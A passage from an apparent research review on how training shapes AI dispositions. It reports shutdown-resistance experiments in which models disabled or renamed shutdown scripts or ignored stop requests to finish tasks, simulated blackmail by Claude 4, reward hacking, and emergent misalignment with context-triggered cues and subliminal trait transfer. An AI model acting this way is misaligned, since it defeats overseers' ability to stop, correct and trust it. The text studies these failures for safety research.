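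Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with different wordings, using 1,000 runs for each. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down. The model complied in 7% of runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the user told it beforehand to comply with any shutdown message. In the remaining runs, it said it needed to finish its task or save its progress, and sometimes it tried to disable or rename the shutdown script. When told clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction, it complied every time, even when the message added that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clearer instructions.

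These results are strong evidence against a robust drive to survive for its own sake, at least in this setting. Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions. Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and they worked less well in DeepMind's version of the test. DeepMind's researchers therefore accept that the models might have a mild preference for survival, but think this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

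They also ran a version with the original wording in which the shutdown message came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This fits the ambiguity explanation, because the instructions no longer conflicted. But we'd expect the same result from a model with a drive to finish its current task, because the shutdown no longer interrupted that task.

A commenter on the post argued that the models had noticed that shutdown would stop them from completing their task, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. Someone replied that the models did show this narrow means-end reasoning, and denied only that the test revealed a general tendency toward self-preservation. The commenter didn't think the distinction mattered, because a model that thinks harder will find that staying on helps with many tasks. They mainly disagree about future models. Clear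 instructions may be enough now, but developers can't write an instruction for every useful means a more capable model might discover.

### Stopping recent agents in the middle of a task

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven recent models respond to shutdown requests in more ordinary situations. The researchers inserted the requests into recordings of coding work, some from benchmarks and some from real developers' sessions. The requests had a digital signature, and the models had a tool for checking that they came from the authorized operator. Across 63,000 trials, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed to comply at most 0.3% of the time in any setting. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

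In earlier trials, the shutdown requests were unsigned and the models had no way to verify them. On the same benchmark, Qwen's resistance rate was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%, while both were 0% with verification. Some of this resistance may be sensible caution, because anyone could have written an unsigned message. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 out of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

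Doubt about who sent the request can't explain every refusal, because 61% of refusals in real developers' sessions came after the model had successfully verified the request. In some answers, the model put the task first or said it was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 received a message to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

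The wording of the requests provides further evidence that unfinished work matters. In all three collections of recordings, models resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. Cancellation removes the reason to continue for a model driven to finish its work, but not for one driven to stay switched on. The comparison is imperfect because, in real developers' sessions, models resisted an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer almost as little (0.4% compared with 0.3%), even though that message didn't cancel the task.

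Biyani and colleagues point out that their test covers only goals given in the prompt. It would miss a model that resists shutdown because of a goal it acquired in training, or one that persuades its operator never to request a shutdown. They also tested only finished models, so their results can't show whether resistance grew or shrank during training.

### Changing what the pretraining text says about AI

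Researchers can test the imitation explanation by changing the stories about AI in the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary text, and another used text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The models answered 4,174 questions about what they would do as an AI assistant. Each question offered an acceptable action and a harmful one that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

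The invented documents covered the situations in only some of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

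The left column exaggerates the general effect of the invented documents, because each question had thousands of documents describing an AI's choice in a similar situation. The right column is a fairer test. Removing discussion of AI nearly halved the rate of harmful choices, so ordinary writing about AI apparently makes models more likely to choose such actions. Examples of good behaviour had a large effect even in situations they didn't cover, but examples of bad behaviour had no effect in such situations.

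The advantage from good examples lasted through post-training. All four models received the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read extra stories about bad AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, whereas simple imitation would have made it worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

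This is the clearest evidence that text about AI can cause a model to choose self-preservation, but it comes from multiple-choice answers. A base model that picks the harmful action may only be predicting what an AI would do. The researchers trained only one model per condition. They also didn't use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so we don't know whether the differences would persist after the long reinforcement learning that reasoning models now receive.

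In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed people in simulated agent tasks. They considered whether the rewards had accidentally encouraged blackmail, whether it had spread from other training, or whether safety training had left a gap that the models filled with expectations from pretraining. They now favour the last explanation. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and a dramatic plot. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI character had a name other than Claude. Fine-tuning a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs made bad behaviour less common in such tests, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

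Kutasov and colleagues also found that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence that the rewards weren't the problem. But their training included tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so this doesn't show what happens when rewards cover only capabilities. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test. The Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scores are weak evidence of a general improvement, because Anthropic had trained both models on similar scenarios. In situations unlike the training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than its successors.

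Imitation explains the blackmail results fairly well, since the tests resemble fiction and the character's name affects the results. It is less convincing for coding agents that ignore a stop request to submit a fix, where an unfinished task and uncertainty about the request are simpler explanations. Only the task-training explanation predicts that self-preservation grows in training that does not reward it, and researchers have hardly tested that prediction. The OLMo-3 study followed one model through training but used written scenarios, and the shutdown tests covered only fully trained agents. A direct test would give checkpoints from a single capabilities run the same shutdown requests, before and after they finish a task, and check whether resistance increases across checkpoints only when the task is unfinished.

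## Why can the same training content lead to different dispositions?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, training on stories about well-behaved AIs improved a model's choices even in situations the stories didn't cover. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers can also have broad effects. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow flaw makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. In the best-known experiment, whether this happened depended on why the user had asked for the flawed answers.

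### Insecure code with and without a good reason

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers contained only code, with no warning. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

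The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in this version the users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. This copy did not become misaligned in the same way, and neither did one trained on secure code. A general loss of safety training did not cause the misalignment. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did so without the broad hostility, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

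Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models but reached a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1. The rate also depends on the questions used to test for it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original experiments found a rate of only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment at rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports.

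### Which character would write this?

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning moves the model towards a persona that would plausibly give the training answers. A helpful assistant rarely puts a security flaw into someone's program without telling them, but a malicious character might do so often. If the user asks for the flaw, both would write it, so the code is no longer evidence of which persona wrote it.

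Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, describe this kind of reasoning in terms of probability. For two characters $c_1$ and $c_2$ and training data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(c_1\mid D)}{P(c_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid c_1)}{P(D\mid c_2)}\times\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} .$$

The last fraction is the odds between the characters before fine-tuning. The fraction before it compares how likely each character was to produce the data.

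As an invented example, suppose a helpful assistant would put an unrequested flaw in 1% of its programs and a malicious character would put one in 50%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. Even if those odds start at one in a million, four programs raise them to about 6 to 1. If the user requests the flaw and both characters would supply it 95% of the time, the flawed programs leave the odds unchanged.

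After GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples, most of its answers to the selected questions were still not misaligned, so the training had not simply replaced one character with another.

A character who is malicious only when writing code fits the examples as well as one who is malicious everywhere, so by the formula, the examples don't change the odds between the two. The outcome depends on which one the model favoured before fine-tuning. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that pretraining favours broad characters, because its text contains few people whose whole outlook changes for a single topic. They also cite experiments by Edward Turner and others on bad medical advice, in which a model needed larger weight changes to confine its bad behaviour to medicine than to become misaligned in general.

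A commenter on this work suggested that fine-tuning strengthens circuits the network already has for acting like a generic bad AI, instead of building a special case for one topic.

If these characters come from pretraining, emergent misalignment shouldn't require a model that has already been trained as an assistant. Betley, Warncke and colleagues found it in a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. That model answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a web-programming template. They warn that it was sometimes hard to tell a misaligned answer from an insecure program.

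### Harmless answers that evoke a person or an era

On this explanation, even training answers that aren't bad can change a model's disposition if some other character would be much more likely to give them. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it named bird species, always using 19th-century names that are no longer in use. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century, saying that the United States had 38 states and citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

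In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact is harmless and fits many other people, but the model still took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. A filter for suspicious examples would have nothing to remove, because only the combination of facts points to Hitler.

A model can even adopt goals opposite to those in its training data. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When a prompt said the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model sometimes adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. A reader objected that the training goals were specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognise them. One of the researchers agreed that a fan might have anticipated the result, but replied that developers won't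 generally know which background knowledge a model will connect. In one of the later films, the good Terminator is already protecting people in 1984, so the model could just as reasonably have stayed benevolent.

All this supports the persona explanation, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results. They say they have no general theory of which datasets will generalise in this way.

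### Was the character there before fine-tuning?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also looked for the character inside the network, using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. As Betley, Warncke and colleagues report, training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to coding. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and turning it up or down changes how misaligned the model is.

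Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful training begins. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, differences in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference in each, out of 5,120 dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

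Nadaf then removed this shared structure from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the share at 27.5%. Adding the structure to the original model, which had received no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time while the text stayed coherent. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced none.

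This is strong evidence that the structure can carry broad misalignment, at least in this one model. It is weaker evidence that the structure is specifically a bad character, because removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on. The score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. Perhaps giving reckless advice on one subject is already part of that character. But Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as the broad one, so anything that made all answers look better would have caused the same drop. Timing also mattered, because removing the structure after the harmful training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

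Nadaf also revisited the comparison between unexplained insecure code and the same code requested for a class. The first update on the unexplained version pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers than the first update on the class version. The difference was consistent but small, about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. After full training, the model gave misaligned answers in 4.5% to 8.0% of cases when trained on the class version and in 1.8% to 5.2% when trained on the unexplained version. This smaller model's answers therefore didn't show the contrast that Betley, Warncke and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

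### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that we don't need an evil persona to explain these results. They took 822 real user prompts that could be answered harmfully. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, versus about −0.07 for the same models without fine-tuning.

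The relationship is probably looser for single prompts than that figure suggests, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer that gave the best result. The correlation is also confounded in the datasets of bad advice, where the closest prompts tended to be the most open-ended and so left more room for a harmful answer. But it also appeared for insecure code, where the closest prompts didn't tend to be the most open-ended.

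The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half on average. When Li and colleagues told models to be evil, distance predicted little, with an average correlation of −0.08, though individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The internal direction associated with misalignment sometimes differed between models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

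These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model becomes a single evil character who behaves the same everywhere. Something like a persona is still needed, though, because distance from the training data predicts where the bad behaviour will appear but doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code would recommend murder rather than, say, give careless answers. A persona that becomes more active the more a prompt resembles the training data would fit both sets of findings.

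### Does fine-tuning damage the personas?

Another possibility is that harmful training degrades the model's general ability to represent characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models from four families play 100 different people and answer a morality questionnaire ten times as each. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating for 19% of its answers before training on insecure code and 73% after, so its characters had become cruder. Characters also became less stable, with a measure of how consistently each repeated its own answers falling by 75% on average across the four families.

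The models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions perfectly, so the damage wasn't a general loss of ability. But fine-tuning on secure code caused much of the same damage. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48% and lowered consistency by 60% on average, yet it did not make GPT-4o misaligned. Some degradation therefore seems to come with any fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente present this degradation as happening alongside a shift in character. That is the sensible reading, since blurred characters alone would not explain why the answers turn malicious.

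### Training a model to cheat, with permission

The harmful examples so far came from supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning can have the same effect when it rewards cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models at Anthropic on coding tasks with exploitable scoring. The models learned to exploit the scoring, and they also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although they were rewarded only for passing tests.

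If cheating makes a model worse because it is what a bad character would do, as the persona explanation holds, then permitting it should prevent this effect. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that requests or allows the unwanted behaviour, and developers leave the instruction out when they use the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's experiments, and that the company has begun to use it in training Claude.

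In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) compared this with instilling the same permission as a belief beforehand. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from long conversations in which another model probes for bad behaviour. The other two are how often the model tries blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it frames a colleague for a violation to expand its own role.

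Five runs without a remedy learned to cheat and scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the prompt included the statement that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still learned to cheat, but they scored close to models that never learned to cheat.

To instil the belief, the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents explaining that cheating in training helps developers find and fix faults. The model seemed convinced, since it defended this view in debates and under hostile questioning and judged its own cheating more favourably. Yet after the same reinforcement learning, the four runs that had learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents.

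Part of the increase came from the documents, which made the model more willing to use blackmail even before reinforcement learning. The difference remained when the researchers left out the blackmail test. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour that they were meant to replace.

In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents that described models that cheat as *consequentialists*, who judge actions by their results. The original model did not make this association, and learning to cheat did not by itself make it more consequentialist. When it was trained on the documents first and then learned to cheat, it gave markedly more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Documents could apparently create a new link, even though they could not undo an old one. This difference may be a matter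 of scale, since the experiments used one model, one set of tasks and far less text than pretraining.

The failure counts against the simplest version of the persona explanation. If the model had used its new belief to interpret its cheating, the belief should have worked as well as the instruction did. A model can evidently state and defend a belief without that belief governing how it generalises from later training. This doesn't undermine the o3 experiments with instilled beliefs about graders, because those measured the effect on the model's actions directly.

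Inoculation through the prompt doesn't always work either. Golechha and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, built their own tasks to reproduce Anthropic's results and found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny found a benefit using some of the same tests, so it must depend on details of the model or the training that nobody has yet identified.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

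A remedy can also seem to work because the tests don't resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment, first with the usual questions and then with questions that contained a cue from training.

| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
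| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code for legitimate purposes | Answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | User is bored on a fishing trip, not a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The third row qualifies the comparison that made emergent misalignment famous. Giving the training examples a legitimate purpose did not stop GPT-4.1 from becoming misaligned, but it confined most of the misalignment to prompts that mention such a purpose. With the same cue, GPT-4o's rate of misalignment was only 0.3%. Adding harmless data, by contrast, hid much of GPT-4o's misalignment, and the model passed the ordinary tests even when 90% of the examples were insecure code.

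The cue brings back insecure code or poisonous recipes along with the whole range of other bad behaviour, including dangerous advice and extreme opinions on unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training both shifts behaviour generally and creates a tendency tied to features of the training prompts, and that the remedies mostly reduce the general shift. In terms of Bayes' rule, a character who is malicious only when such features are present fits the mixed data better than one who is malicious everywhere.

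Inoculation prompts can become cues themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts again, this time with a distinctive answer format and a large majority of harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked in that format. They then retrained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most runs, the retrained model nearly always claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was present and almost never did otherwise. It also claimed to be Hitler in a substantial share of answers when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

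A developer who didn't know the training data probably wouldn't think to test that sentence. But the results varied widely between runs, and a different inoculation prompt caused much less trouble. With that prompt, Hitler returned only under very similar wording.

These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, often on answers written by another model. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, usually with its reasoning included, and both seem to reduce misalignment. In a test where models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's text, and 11.6% after training on its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. This may be why inoculation worked better in Anthropic's experiments. But those results also depended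 on context. After further safety training on conversations, Anthropic's models that had learned to cheat looked fine in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of their misalignment remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

### Passing on a trait through numbers

A careful reader might notice that the facts about Hitler belong together, but in *subliminal learning* a model acquires a trait from data that have no meaningful connection with it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and used them to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

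Misalignment can spread in the same way. The researchers used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of other teachers, including a teacher trained on insecure code with a legitimate purpose. When a student was trained on the misaligned teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for any sign of bad intent, about 8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of the other teachers.

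The student's preferences did not change when Cloud and colleagues put the same lists of numbers in a prompt instead of training on them, so the numbers don't contain a code that the model can read. Most students also didn't pick up the teacher's preferences when the teacher was a different model. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably started from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let teacher and student both begin with weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small training step $\Delta_T=-\varepsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$, where $L$ is a loss that falls as the teacher acquires the trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the network's outputs on the number prompts change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, that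 step is $\Delta_S=\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta_T$ for some positive $\alpha$, so

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\alpha\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

The student's weights can't move against the teacher's. If the teacher's step changed the numbers it generates at all, the student's weights move partly in the same direction as the teacher's, and $L$ falls for the student too. This happens even though the prompts were about numbers and the trait was about owls.

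If the student starts from other weights, a different matrix replaces one of the two $J$s, so the result is no longer a square and can have either sign. The student's outputs also differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and training it to imitate the teacher will correct those differences too.

Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for any neural network, but it covers only one small step by each model. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher was given an instruction and its weights never changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation. An instruction to love owls has roughly the effect of adding a fixed direction to the model's activations, and the student learns to add that direction without the instruction. Part of the direction is specific to each model, so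 a different model benefits less from learning it. When researchers added an animal's direction by hand and the model's preferences did not change, as with giraffes and raccoons, the preference for that animal did not transfer through numbers either.

Starting teacher and student from the same weights appears to make transfer much stronger, but it does not appear to be necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer in every pairing it tested. Some of these models had different starting weights, pretraining text or sizes, and one pair, Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, had different architectures, although they split text into tokens in similar ways. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reaches a similar view of the evidence as a whole. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes the stricter position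 that a shared start is necessary, because only then do the two networks connect a preference with the same slight changes in the numbers.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* limits how complicated the change can be. In the open models they tested, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

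The effect also depended on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher with Qwen's standard system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when that prompt was present and 12.9% when there was none. Testing the student without the prompt would have shown almost no effect. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so we can't tell whether those results also depend on LoRA.

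## Can a model's dispositions be forecast before it is trained?

Nobody reading the owl-loving teacher's lists of numbers would have expected them to change another model's favourite animal. Such cases could be rare, and a careful reader might be able to foresee the effects of most training data. To test this, Chen and colleagues built AlignmentForecastBench, the benchmark for their forecasting procedure. It contains more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular failure more common.

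### How the benchmark decides what happened

The questions combine 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, including sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Ten of the datasets each show one failure in one field. In the sycophancy dataset, for example, an assistant enthusiastically approves flawed business plans. GPT-4o wrote these answers. The researchers kept an answer only if GPT-5 could identify the failure in it but would still let it through when acting as a safety reviewer. Six datasets contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 datasets come from two real collections of training conversations, and most have bad examples mixed in.

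To measure a failure, the researchers ask a model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, and count how often it picks the one bad option. They repeat this after fine-tuning. A failure has emerged only if the rate rises consistently across the questions, by a statistical test at the 5% level, and if the average rise is also larger than

$$\tau=\hat\mu+K\hat\sigma .$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets cause in the same model, measured on the same failure. The researchers choose $K$ for each model so that harmless data rarely pass the threshold. If harmless data raise a model's deception rate by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and $K$ is 2, then only a rise of more than 2 points counts.

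A forecaster might do well just by learning the quirks of certain models or datasets, so the researchers kept the five strongest models and nine datasets out of the forecasters' training and used them for the main test. This puts the forecaster roughly in the position of a developer who knows how older, weaker models responded to older data. The failure emerged in 95 of the test's 426 questions.

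### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster answers five questions. The failure emerges in two of them, which the forecaster had given probabilities of 60% and 30%. It doesn't emerge in the other three, which the forecaster had given 40%, 20% and 10%.

*AUROC* measures how well the forecaster ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. The example has six pairs of one case of each kind, and only the pair of 30% and 40% is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

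AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so halving all five probabilities would leave it unchanged, but the Brier score would worsen from 0.17 to 0.25. The halved forecasts would probably also be badly *calibrated*. A forecaster is well calibrated if failures given a 30% chance emerge about 30% of the time. A good ranking is enough to tell which of two datasets is riskier, but deciding whether a risk is acceptable also requires calibration.

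### How well different forecasters did

Chen and colleagues showed frontier models 100 examples from each dataset, a description of the target model, its current failure rate and the rule for emergence. They also asked the target models to forecast their own behaviour, in case a model has information that other models lack about how training would change it.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target models forecasting themselves | 0.448 |
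| 17 frontier models reading the data | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Each failure's base rate, without the data | 0.713 |
| Three frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given four signals | 0.785 |
| Simple formula using the same four signals | 0.801 |

Every frontier model that read the data did worse than a baseline that used only how often each failure had emerged in earlier runs. The best of these models, Opus 4.6, scored 0.653. The models forecasting themselves did worse than chance, but they were also weaker than the frontier models, so this may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a particular difficulty predicting themselves.

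A frontier model made considerably better forecasts when it was shown how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. However, those models have to be trained first, which is expensive.

### Four signals and one formula

In the best forecaster, an "auditor" (GPT-5) searches and samples the full dataset of 1,000 examples, usually looking at 100 to 200 of them, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the examples, and scores how coherently the data push towards each failure. This produces two of the four signals.

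- $\alpha$ is the failure's base rate, or how often it emerged in the earlier training runs.
- $\gamma$ is the score for how coherently the dataset pushes towards the failure in question.
- $B$ is the dataset's highest such score for any of the failures. It stands for a general push towards misbehaviour.
- $b$ is how often the model already picks the bad option before fine-tuning.

The researchers rescale each signal so that 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A logistic regression then combines them, with weights fitted to earlier runs:

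$$\hat p=\sigma\big(-1.97+0.96\,\alpha+2.40\,B-0.50\,\gamma-0.19\,b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ again turns a sum into a probability. If every signal is average, the forecast is 12%. If $B$ and $\gamma$ are both one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%, and if both are one below, it falls to 2%.

The negative weight on $\gamma$ is a side effect of using two nearly identical signals, $\gamma$ and $B$, which have a correlation of 0.97. It does not mean that data which push coherently towards deception make deception less likely. Removing either signal from the formula leaves its performance essentially unchanged.

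The formula's Brier score is 0.134, which beats the 0.17 a forecaster would get by always answering "22%". Its probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for frontier models reading the data. When given the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well as the formula, but its Brier score was 0.206, which is worse than always answering "22%".

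### What makes the forecast work

In the runs used to fit the formula, the dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 19%, and the type of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% was noise or depended on particular combinations of model and dataset. Worse datasets, those with a higher $B$, also tended to produce more kinds of failure (correlation 0.79), which fits the idea that narrow training can bring out a generally bad character.

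Yet removing the base rate lowers the formula's AUROC the most, from 0.797 to 0.655, while removing both signals from the data lowers it only to 0.736. (The full formula scores 0.797 here instead of 0.801 because the researchers fitted it to slightly less data.) One likely reason is that six of the nine test datasets are versions of the same collection of conversations, so there are few large differences between datasets for a reader to find.

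To separate these influences, Chen and colleagues also calculated AUROC among cases with the same failure, and among cases with the same dataset.

| Signals used | All cases | Same failure | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and the model's prior rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

The middle column is the most relevant for a developer who wants to know which dataset will make a model deceptive. The base rate doesn't help with this because it is the same for every dataset. In Chen and colleagues' own figures, a forecaster that never looks at the data reaches 0.700, and reading the data adds only about 0.09. These figures don't support their claim that all of the success in this column comes from reading the data.

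That 0.700 comes from using the model's prior rate in reverse, with a lower rate predicting emergence. On its own, the prior rate is a poor predictor across all cases (0.410), because a model that already picks the bad option often is slightly less likely to show emergence. Much of this is due to the scoring. The benchmark measures emergence as a rise from the starting rate, and a higher start leaves a smaller measured rise. A model that was sycophantic all along may therefore show no emergence, so the result doesn't mean that a model's existing tendencies are unimportant.

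This is good evidence that the content of training data helps predict dispositions, though it helps less than the headline figure suggests. Chen and colleagues describe the method as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. The method also covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. It forecasts only failures that someone named in advance, so a forecaster using this list would not have looked for a model that believes it lives in the 19th century.

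### Can forecasts help to clean training data?

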